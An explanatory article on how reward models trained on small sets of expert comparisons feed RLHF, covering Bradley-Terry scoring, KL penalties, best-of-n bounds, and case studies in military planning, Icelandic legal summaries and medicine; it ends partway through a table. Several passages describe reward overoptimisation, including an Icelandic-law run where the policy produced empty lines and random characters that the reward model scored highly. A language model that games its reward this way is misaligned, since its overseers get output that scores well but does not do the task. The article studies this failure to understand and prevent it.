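# Reward models trained on small sets of expert preferences: what 78 percent accuracy means for reinforcement learning from human feedback

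## How do expert comparisons become a reward that trains a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good, but a competent person can pick the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

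Developers can hire large numbers of annotators to judge responses to everyday requests, but medicine, law and defence require expert judges, and the sets of judgments are often small. For example, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) collected 12,340 comparisons of military plans in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* and fitted a reward model that agreed with the experts on 78.4 percent of the comparisons kept out of training. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what the reward model is fitted to do and how the rest of training uses its scores.

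### From example answers to scores

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer well. They first train it on prompts paired with good answers, teaching it to predict each answer piece by piece. The resulting model, called the supervised baseline, is the starting point for later training and the fixed reference for measuring how far the model has drifted.

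A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one response from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing responses this way is called a policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same prompt usually produce a pair of different responses. An expert reads both and marks one as better. The record of this expert comparison holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In its basic form, it doesn't include a grade, the expert's reasons, or whether the choice was easy or close.

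The next step is to train a reward model, which is normally a language model with a small extra layer at the end. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network takes the prompt and response together as input, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. Training adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

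In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model being trained (the policy) generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No expert reads these responses unless the developers collect more comparisons. A few thousand human choices are therefore the basis for a much larger number of automatic scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

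Experts supply choices and the optimiser needs scores. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of their combined strength, so that strengths of 3 and 1 give A a 75 percent chance. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

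P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 100 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score would not change the predictions, and a single score of 2.4 has no meaning by itself. The model also treats the expert's choice as partly random, as if another judge, or the same judge on another day, could have chosen differently. Lambert describes this assumption about people as a useful approximation that often works well.

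Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores plan A 1.27 points above plan B. Since e^−1.27 is about 0.28, the predicted chance that an expert prefers A is 1/1.28, or 78 percent. If the expert does choose A, the loss is 0.25. If the expert chooses B, it is 1.52. (A reward model with no opinion, giving both plans the same score, would incur 0.69 either way.)

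Each comparison moves the two scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the option the expert rejected. That probability is 0.22 if the expert picks A and 0.78 if the expert picks B, so a surprising label moves the scores about three and a half times as much as an expected one. This helps correct the reward model's errors, but it also gives an expert's slip on a clear case more influence than a sound judgment on the same case, and a small data set has fewer other labels to offset the slip. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons, because repeated passes lead to overfitting, where the model memorises its examples and gets worse at new ones.

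The 78 percent in this example means the reward model predicts that about 78 of 100 similar experts comparing these two plans would prefer A. That prediction is about one pair, whereas accuracy is measured over many. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward does. In practice, the expert's recorded choice replaces the true reward. If the reward model puts 784 of 1,000 held-out pairs in the expert's order, its accuracy is 78.4 percent, whatever the score gaps were.

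The accuracy and the predicted probability would both be 78 percent if every held-out pair had a gap of 1.27 and the predicted probabilities were right. Otherwise they can differ widely. A reward model that always scored the preferred response higher, but only by 0.01, would have perfect accuracy while giving each correct choice a probability barely above 50 percent. Multiplying all its scores by a thousand would leave the accuracy unchanged but make every prediction nearly certain. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the training that follows uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gaps matters there.

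### What the optimiser maximises

In the standard formulation, which Razin and colleagues set out, training searches for the policy that maximises

expected score − λ × KL(policy, supervised baseline)

The first term is the average reward-model score of the responses the policy writes. Training on this term alone would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the experts' pairs, for which the scores are guesses.

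The second term restrains the policy by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the baseline's. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the baseline, and averages the results, giving a value in nats. If every response the policy writes has become twice as likely as it was under the baseline, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Razin and colleagues say the term is meant to preserve the abilities the model acquired in earlier training. It also keeps the policy's responses closer to the kind the experts compared, provided that their pairs came from the baseline or a similar model.

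The coefficient λ sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the expected score. The objective has an exact solution, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes from earlier work: the ideal policy multiplies each response's baseline probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the baseline and their scores differ by 1.27. With λ at 1, the better-scoring response becomes 3.6 times as likely as the other, which matches the odds at which the Bradley-Terry model expects experts to prefer it. With λ at 0.1, it becomes about 330,000 times as likely. At 0.02, the value that Imanov and colleagues used, the factor has 28 digits, so the ideal policy would practically never produce the weaker response. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but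 when the penalty is weak, a fairly mild expert preference can still lead a policy to exclude the weaker response almost entirely. The coefficient alone does not show how far a given policy moved from the baseline, which has to be measured by the divergence itself. Some researchers therefore replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximises the expected score subject to a KL divergence of at most K nats.

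No one can compute the ideal policy directly for a language model, because there are too many possible responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common way to approach it in small steps. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt, then makes the response's tokens more likely if it scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, in one round. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

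The clipping rule is easy to confuse with the KL term in the objective, which penalizes divergence from the starting model. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, PPO's built-in limit keeps the policy near its own recent version, so many small steps can still take it far from the starting model. In their runs without a KL penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

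### Best-of-n, the simplest optimiser

One can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the baseline writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore takes n responses' worth of computation.

The selected responses nevertheless follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, and it is possible to say how different. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the baseline is at most

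log n − (n − 1)/n

They also prove that the selected response can beat a single fresh draw from the baseline at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the same reward model is the judge. Intuitively, the fresh draw is one of n + 1 responses from the same source, so it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence at most (nats) | Win rate over the baseline at most |
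|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the baseline even when n is large. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a divergence of about 10 nats.

Earlier papers treated the KL formula for best-of-n sampling as an equality. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that has just two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With four samples, the bad output is selected only if all four draws are bad, a chance of 1 in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats where the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true value can never exceed log 2, which corresponds to always giving the good output. The error is small when every possible response is very improbable, so that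 the n samples rarely include duplicates. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, so the older published curves are probably not far off for them. For short answers with few alternatives, the formula can badly overstate how far selection has shifted the output distribution.

### Gold reward and proxy reward

An 80 percent win rate under the reward model does not establish that an expert would prefer the selected answer 80 percent of the time. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score that training maximises, from the gold reward, which is the quality people actually want. Aouad and colleagues describe the gold reward as "never observed". Each choice an expert makes between two answers gives evidence about it, and the proxy is an estimate built from that evidence.

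This makes the gap between the two hard to study with people. Gao and colleagues explain that accurate estimates of human preference need many labels, that the differences of interest are often small, and that tracing a curve requires measurements at many points during optimisation. They therefore used a strong reward model in place of human judges. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, treated its scores as the gold reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxies on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the proxies by best-of-n and by PPO. Since the gold model can score any response with very little effort, they could track both rewards during optimisation and find the onset of overoptimisation, the stage at which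 proxy reward still rises while gold reward stalls or falls.

The same design is still in use. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, drawn from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labeled pairs.

A gold model standing in for experts labels more consistently than any panel of experts would. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels contain no mistakes or disagreements. Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which the gold model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable noise scale. When two responses differ by 1.27 in gold reward, doubling that scale from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of a correct label from 78 to 65 percent. But this noise is independent from one pair to the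 next, so it doesn't reproduce the errors experts make when they share a blind spot or tire towards the end of a long document. It seems reasonable to trust these experiments on the general shape of the relation between proxy and gold reward, but to be more careful about applying their numbers to a field where the judges are surgeons or staff officers.

The stand-in also eases the main constraint in such fields, the supply of expert judgments. An expert's time is expensive, and the material can be long. The military planning model of Imanov and colleagues writes plans of 20 to 50 pages, so carefully comparing two could mean reading 40 to 100 pages. Few people are qualified to do this; by their account, only 2.3 percent of military officers reach the strategic-level positions where this expertise is found. They say 47 senior strategists served as annotators for the earlier, supervised stage.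 If the same 47 had also made the 12,340 comparisons, in equal shares and on plans of that length, each would have read more than 10,000 pages to make about 260 choices.

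## What has been reported in defence, law and medicine?

Studies that train language models on professional judgments differ in who compared the responses, how many pairs they compared, and whether experts or an automatic metric judged the final policy. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without those details. The military planning system has the most complete set of reported numbers, so readers can check whether they are consistent.

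### A military planning system

Imanov and colleagues describe GIPFEL-I, a planning model with 70 billion parameters, and a smaller model that runs wargames. Only the planning model went through RLHF. They first pretrained it for 180 days on military doctrine, campaign histories and policy studies, then spent 45 days on supervised training with 2,847 historical campaign plans. The 47 strategists who annotated those plans ranged from colonels to four-star officers.

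RLHF took a further 30 days. Experts judged plans "on quality and doctrinal adherence" in the 12,340 comparisons. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and reached 78.4 percent accuracy. PPO then optimised the planning model against the reward model's scores, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and four passes through each batch of 2,048 samples. The average reward ended 1.87 above the supervised baseline, and experts preferred the new model's plans to the baseline's 67.3 percent of the time. A separate measure of consistency with doctrine rose from 84 to 91 percent.

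### Does a reward gain of 1.87 fit a win rate of 67.3 percent?

The rise in reward and the win rate measure the same change, using the reward model's scores and the experts' choices respectively. If the scores are in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula, a plan that scores 1.87 higher than its rival should win 1/(1 + e^−1.87), or 87 percent, of comparisons. The 67.3 percent win rate from the experts corresponds to a gap of log(0.673/0.327), or 0.72. The gain implied by the experts' choices is therefore less than two fifths of the rise in reward.

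It is tempting to read the difference as overoptimisation. But the calculation depends on assumptions that Imanov and colleagues give no means of checking.

Developers sometimes rescale a reward model's scores before running PPO, for instance to a standard deviation of 1. A gain of 1.87 would then mean 1.87 standard deviations, and converting it to a win rate would require the original standard deviation. The reported gain and win rate would match if that had been 0.39, which seems small for a reward model with 78.4 percent accuracy. If scores varied so little and the predicted probabilities were right, the model would agree with experts on only about 60 percent of pairs. This objection is weaker if the experts compared plans from more varied sources than the baseline. It is also unclear whether the 1.87 was calculated after subtracting the KL penalty. If it was, the gain in score before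 the penalty was larger by 0.2 for every 10 nats of divergence, and the mismatch is worse.

The gap of 1.87 is also a mean, and gaps that vary between pairs can lower the expected win rate. Suppose the new model's plans score the same as the baseline's on half the prompts and 3.74 higher on the rest. The mean gap is still 1.87, but the expected win rate falls to 74 percent, because the win probability on the prompts with large gaps can't exceed 100 percent. If the gaps followed a bell curve, they would need a standard deviation of about 3.8 to bring the win rate down to 67.3 percent on their own. The new model would then score below the baseline on nearly a third of pairs, despite being trained to score higher. This could happen with very diverse prompts, but it would be a poor result for the optimiser.

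The judges may also have been less consistent than the experts who supplied the training comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some noise. To lower the win rate from 87 percent to 67.3 percent, the judges would need to reverse about one choice in four at random on top of that.

Some combination of these explanations could account for the whole difference, but so could overoptimisation. Expert judgments at several points during training, plotted against KL divergence, would help separate these possibilities, but Imanov and colleagues plot only the reward. A win rate of 67.3 percent would still be a real improvement over the baseline, but it does not show that the 1.87 measures how much better the plans became.

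### Gaps and inconsistencies in the military figures

Imanov and colleagues do not report the size of the held-out set used to measure the 78.4 percent accuracy, or whether they held out whole scenarios or only individual pairs. If plans for the same scenario appeared in both the training and held-out sets, the reward model could have done well partly by recognising scenarios it had already seen. Imanov and colleagues also omit the KL divergence that the policy reached and the number of comparisons used to calculate the win rate.

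There is also no reported measure of how often experts agreed on which plan was better. The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) refers to the annotation of historical plans in the supervised stage. Two strategists can agree fairly well on how to annotate one plan and still disagree about which of two long plans is better. Without a measure of agreement on these comparisons, one can't tell whether 78.4 percent is close to the best any reward model could do.

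It is also unclear how independent the evaluation was. Imanov and colleagues interviewed 47 senior strategists to set the system's requirements, had 47 annotate the training plans, and had a panel of 47 evaluate the results. These appear to be the same people. If they also made the 12,340 comparisons, which can't be determined from the text, then the same officers defined a good plan, supplied the preferences used to train the model, and judged its results. The win rate would then show that the model had learned this group's preferences, but it would be much weaker evidence of what other officers would think of the plans.

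Several other figures do not fit together:

- The training corpus contains 2 billion tokens, but the model processed 2.048 trillion, which means 1,024 passes through the same text. A model with 70 billion parameters should memorise much of a text it has read a thousand times, so its loss on training text should fall far below its loss on new text. The reported figures show no difference at all. The final training loss was 1.87 and the validation perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, was 6.49, exactly e^1.87. The wargaming model's figures match in the same way after 1,200 passes.
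- The doctrine in the corpus amounts to 520 million tokens from 336 publications, which elsewhere come to just over 40,000 pages. That is about 13,000 tokens per page, where a densely printed page holds perhaps a thousand.
- The three training stages add up to 255 days. For a paper dated January 2026, pretraining must have ended by about the middle of November 2025, yet the corpus includes material from 2026.
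- The breakdown of the panel by rank implies an average of 25.4 years' experience, but the stated average is 23.
- The main test of plan quality compares five sets of ratings and reports an F statistic of 47.3. Recomputing it from the published means and standard deviations, with 47 ratings per set, gives about 34. The differences would still be statistically significant.

The number 2,847 also appears three times, as the count of annotated campaign plans, of wargame transcripts and of campaign histories. The reward gain and the pretraining loss are both given as 1.87. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and a copying error would make the comparison with the win rate meaningless.

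The reward-model results could still be correct, and an accuracy of 78.4 percent is unremarkable in itself. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for counselling dialogue, most models ranked between 73 and 84 percent of pairs correctly. But Imanov and colleagues withhold the model's weights and what they call classified training data, so outsiders cannot check the results, and the published figures do not inspire much confidence. Their paper is a useful example of the numbers a developer in this field might present and the questions to ask about them, but its evidence is too weak to establish that 12,340 expert comparisons were enough to improve military plans.

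### Summaries of Icelandic court rulings

The legal study is much smaller, but it includes an account of what went wrong. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) used rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court, each with a summary written by a lawyer. Only 2,613 rulings were short enough for their models to process together with the summary. They used 2,013 of these for supervised training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They used the longer rulings as extra training text in an earlier stage.

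They trained two models: GPT-SW3, which has 1.3 billion parameters and whose earlier training data included Nordic languages, and Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was originally trained mostly on English. After supervised training, they used the model with the best ROUGE score to generate summaries for a set of preferred and rejected pairs. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences a generated summary shares with a reference summary. They do not report how many pairs they made, who chose the preferred summaries, or how accurate the reward model was on held-out pairs. They give only an upper limit of about 2,600 rows for the whole data set, which they contrast with roughly 120,000 in an earlier study of summarisation.

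The reward model overfitted easily, so the researchers limited its training to a single pass at a low learning rate. When they ran PPO against it, the policy soon began producing strings of empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings, which scored well but were not summaries. Both the reward and the KL divergence rose sharply. Such text probably resembled nothing in the training pairs, so the reward model had no basis for scoring it low.

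Harðarson and colleagues then rescaled the rewards to start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training stable but slow, and the policy barely changed over 20 epochs. Without rescaling, the policy had produced gibberish, even though the reward model was equally accurate in both runs. If the raw scores were widely spread, shrinking them made the KL penalty weigh more heavily by comparison, which may be why the policy stopped diverging.

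They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They applied DPO to both models but RLHF only to GPT-SW3, because RLHF needed so much computing power. An attorney then ranked the five resulting models' summaries of 25 rulings and scored each summary's legal accuracy from 1 to 5.

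| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | Average rank by attorney (1 is best) | Legal accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, supervised only | 0.283 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3, RLHF | 0.269 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2, supervised only | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.52 |

DPO was a clear success on GPT-SW3 and RLHF a slight failure when measured by ROUGE, but the attorney ranked the RLHF version first and the DPO version last. Harðarson and colleagues suspect that DPO overfitted. The DPO version's summaries were the only ones to receive full marks for legal accuracy in some cases, but they often scored just 1 or 2.

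The RLHF model ranked first, but its lead over the supervised model was only 0.16 of a rank, or four places in total across 25 rulings. The supervised model did slightly better on both legal accuracy and quality of Icelandic, and two more lawyers who ranked the summaries of five rulings preferred it. RLHF probably barely changed the model, which fits the slow training. The paper's abstract states that preference training improves legal accuracy, but this holds only for Llama 2. On GPT-SW3 both methods lowered it, and every model scored far below the lawyers' own summaries, which scored 4.8.

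### Medicine and the shortage of clinicians' comparisons

A medical study found a similar conflict between automatic scores and expert opinion. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, researchers at one centre compared ways of training a model to support decisions about fertility treatment. The most accurate answers by automatic measures came from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. Yet two reviewers who did not know which model was which picked the supervised model's answer as the best in 51.2 percent of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2 percent, and the plan in the patient's chart in the rest. When the reviewers rated the answers separately, the supervised model's advantage was small and fell just short of statistical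 significance, so the reversal needs confirming with more reviewers.

Clinicians' comparisons are expensive, and many of them turn out to be ties. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, describe a system at Alibaba that trains a Bradley-Terry reward model first on synthetic comparisons and then on experts' comparisons of medical correctness. The experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. Standard training discards ties, so a developer in that position would pay for two judgments to get one usable label. Xu and colleagues add a loss term for tied pairs and report a gain in accuracy of 1 to 2 percent. (As printed, their formula would push the scores of tied answers apart, which is presumably a slip.)

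Preference data sets labelled by experts can be very small. Ten mental health professionals, including senior students of clinical psychology, chatted with *Eeyore* (2025), a model that plays a person with depression, and chose between two replies at each turn. They supplied 317 judgments, and the developers kept 250 for a final round of DPO. Others have looked for a substitute for expert labels. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) had a language model label the pairs in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) drew training data from journal articles in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did pay physicians to compare answers, but turned their choices into checklists and used those as the reward.

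| Study | Source of the training signal | Clinicians' part | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eeyore* | 250 comparisons, no reward model | Ten professionals made the comparisons | DPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | 34,329 pairs with labels from GPT-4o | Two therapists checked 200 pairs | DPO, with and without the reward model |
| Lin and colleagues | 18,569 question-answer pairs from psychiatry articles | Five experts wrote the criteria; three clinicians checked 521 pairs | A variant of GRPO |
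| Lyu and colleagues | Checklists for 7,034 questions | Three physicians compared each pair; physicians revised the checklists | GRPO |

#### A counselling reward model with 98 percent accuracy

Zhang and colleagues collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counselling and had four language models from a pool of 20 answer each one. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on seven principles, such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy, which the team wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry. They paired answers whose average scores differed by at least one point. The test pairs were even easier to tell apart, because they included only the best and worst answers to each message.

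On 2,324 such pairs, their two reward models reached accuracies of 98.1 and 97.8 percent. These figures are far higher than the military system's 78.4 percent, but they measure agreement with GPT-4o on pairs selected for a wide gap in quality. Two professional therapists who judged 200 pairs from the data set agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5 percent of the time on average and with each other 87 percent of the time. Even a reward model that reproduced every GPT-4o label would therefore disagree with a therapist on about one pair in nine. Much of the accuracy also required no counselling data, since the same base models scored almost 82 percent on this test after training only on HelpSteer2, a general preference data set.

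Agreement can be much lower on pairs that were not filtered this way. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues on only 65.5 percent of comparisons, even with ties excluded. That study used different responses and a different measure of agreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of pairs can matter a lot.

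Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with DPO on the fixed pairs and, separately, with an iterative version of DPO. In the iterative version, the policy generated eight responses to each message, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. They then compared the models' responses with GPT-4o's own, again using GPT-4o as the judge. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model won 29.3 percent of these comparisons. Ordinary DPO raised this to 72.9 percent, and the iterative version raised it to 87.0 percent.

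Part of the gain came from longer answers. When the models were told to write answers about as long as GPT-4o's, the win rate fell to 49.3 percent for ordinary DPO and 77.0 percent for the iterative version. The reward model still made a large difference, with the iterative version almost 28 points ahead. But GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so any bias it has would shape the policy in training and then raise its score in evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can transfer one judge's preferences to a policy, but weaker evidence that therapists would see an improvement of the same size.

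Picking the best of eight responses is also harder than ranking two, because the right answer has to outscore seven others. The best model overall in *PRMB* ranked 86.46 percent of pairs correctly but chose correctly from larger sets only 67.00 percent of the time. The runner-up, a general language model acting as judge, scored lower on pairs (77.96 percent) but higher on the larger sets (73.44 percent). A developer who chose between the two by pairwise accuracy would have picked the model that was worse at finding the best response in a larger set.

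#### Checking a psychiatric reward model against clinicians

Lin and colleagues wanted a small model that could reason about psychiatric questions without experts having to mark every response. Their reward model learned from published articles to judge clinical accuracy, clarity and organisation. They tested it on 521 pairs of responses that three clinicians had assessed. Among pairs where both the reward model and the clinicians had a preference, the two agreed on 71.7 percent for clinical accuracy, 97.2 percent for organisation and 100 percent for clarity.

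The reward model was therefore least accurate on the criterion that matters most to a patient, and even the 71.7 percent may overstate its accuracy. Each pair consisted of one response from the original 8-billion-parameter model and one from the version trained against this reward model. The clinicians found fewer clinical errors in the trained version's response in 48.9 percent of cases, more in 22.3 percent, and no difference in the rest. So always picking the trained version, without reading either response, would have matched their judgment on 69 percent of the pairs where they found a difference. The same rule would have scored about 96 percent on clarity. The comparison is approximate, because the reward model rated some of these pairs as ties, but it leaves little evidence that the reward model could identify which answers were clinically better.

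The training did seem to help overall. On 1,737 difficult exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 28.3 to 32.4 percent, slightly above the 30.9 percent that Lin and colleagues measured for senior medical students. Ordinary GRPO achieved part of this gain, finishing one to two points behind the new method. The questions have reference answers, so this measure of improvement does not depend on the reward model's scores. The clinicians' assessments also indicate improvement, but clarity improved more often than clinical accuracy, and the trained model made more clinical errors than before on more than a fifth of questions.

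#### What physicians' choices contribute

Lyu and colleagues give the most detailed account of physicians' comparisons. They took 7,034 medical questions from public preference data sets, each with two answers, and had three physicians compare every pair. All three agreed on 55.2 percent of pairs, and the kappa was 0.47, which is usually considered moderate agreement. The physicians agreed less with the original users' choices than with each other, which supports asking experts rather than relying on lay preferences.

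Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 each question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and had it draft a checklist of what a good answer should contain, rather than fitting a reward model to the choices. One physician suggested corrections and another audited them, repeating the process until they agreed. During training, a language model marked each new response against the checklist, and GRPO used the mark as the reward. Lyu and colleagues report that the physicians' work took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question, and cost $15,173. That is cheap for expert supervision, but the time per question suggests that the reviews were quick.

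On the hard portion of HealthBench, a test that marks answers to health questions against checklists, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 5.2 to 22.9 percent with the drafts the physicians had revised. With the unrevised drafts it reached 21.2 percent, so most of the gain did not require the physicians' edits. The edits added about four points on the full benchmark, but the unrevised drafts did better on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, at 85.3 against 81.7. The drafts already incorporated the physicians' choices between answers, so these results do not show that the physicians contributed little. Measuring the value of those choices would require another run with drafts based on the original users' preferences, or on no preference at all.

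A clinician's overall preference may not be the right thing for a reward model to learn. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, while Llama 3.3, second from the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8 percent. Clinicians did not assess every model on the same cases, and some models faced harder questions involving images, so the ranking does not compare the models fairly. But across the twelve models in the main results, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero (about −0.06, calculated from the published table, although the accompanying plot gives −0.61).

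Elhassan and colleagues also found that, in individual choices, surface features including length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. The analysis is descriptive, and completeness can make an answer clinically better as well as better presented. Still, a reward model trained on such choices could predict them well on held-out pairs while learning mostly surface features.

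## What does 78 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons mean?

A reward model that guessed at random would agree with the experts on 50 percent of held-out pairs. This is the usual floor, although a rule that reads neither response can do better, and one scored 69 percent in the psychiatric study. Experts sometimes pick the worse response, so a reward model that always picked the better one would usually score below 100 percent. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it depends on how often the experts err.

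Researchers can measure the ceiling on accuracy in simulations because they know the true ranking. In the noisy experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. Even the gold model, which is right by definition, would match only 66.4 percent of those labels.

### Deriving the ceiling from expert agreement

Nobody knows the true ranking when the judges are people, but one can estimate the ceiling from how often two experts agree. Suppose that one response in each pair is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

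agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate experts make mistakes independently and agree on 78 percent of pairs, each is right on about 87 percent of them. A perfect reward model's measured accuracy against one expert would therefore be about 87 percent, since it would disagree only when the expert is wrong. This is higher than the agreement between two experts because either expert can make a mistake.

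An imperfect reward model that picks the better response with probability q matches an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

Imanov and colleagues do not report how often their experts agreed. If the experts agreed on 78 percent of pairs, a would be about 0.87, and the measured accuracy of 78.4 percent would mean that the reward model picks the better plan about 88 percent of the time (q).

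*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, applies the same reasoning to comparisons in which a judge can choose one plan, the other, or neither. Three travel specialists judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.69 percent of the time, which implies that a typical specialist is right 83.9 percent of the time. An automatic scoring system that matched the specialists on 60.3 percent of pairs would be right on 68.9 percent of them.

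A reward model can match expert labels more often than the experts agree with each other, though their agreement rate is commonly mistaken for the ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports. The experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and the researchers treated this as a practical upper bound for their model, which reached 65.68 percent. But at that rate of agreement, a perfect model would match a single expert on 83 percent of pairs and the majority of three, which is the label they used, on about 92 percent. Their model therefore had much more room to improve than the 71.4 percent figure suggests.

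### How often do experts agree?

Physicians marking answers in HealthBench agreed with each other about 78 percent of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians were deciding whether one answer met a criterion, rather than choosing between two answers. They said yes 77 percent of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree 65 percent of the time.

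Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would barely have reduced disagreement. Physician identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer might raise the ceiling a little by writing clearer scenarios, but these factors explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

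Agreement is lower in a study closer to military planning, in which experts compared long pieces of professional work. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare documents, spreadsheets and other work products without knowing who or what had made them. Comparisons took over an hour on average. The professionals agreed 70.8 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other had a clear preference. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports around 80 percent agreement between human annotators.

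The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), provides an older comparison with ordinary annotators. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. The reward model agreed with the first group on 72.4 percent of comparisons, almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. By the formulas above, it was about as reliable as one more annotator, which is still well short of perfect.

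The table applies the same formulas to 78.4 percent. The last row uses the two therapists who checked the counselling data described earlier.

| Judges | Agreement | Accuracy of a perfect model | What a measured 78.4% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% | 82% | 94% right |
| Report readers, Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 83% | 93% right |
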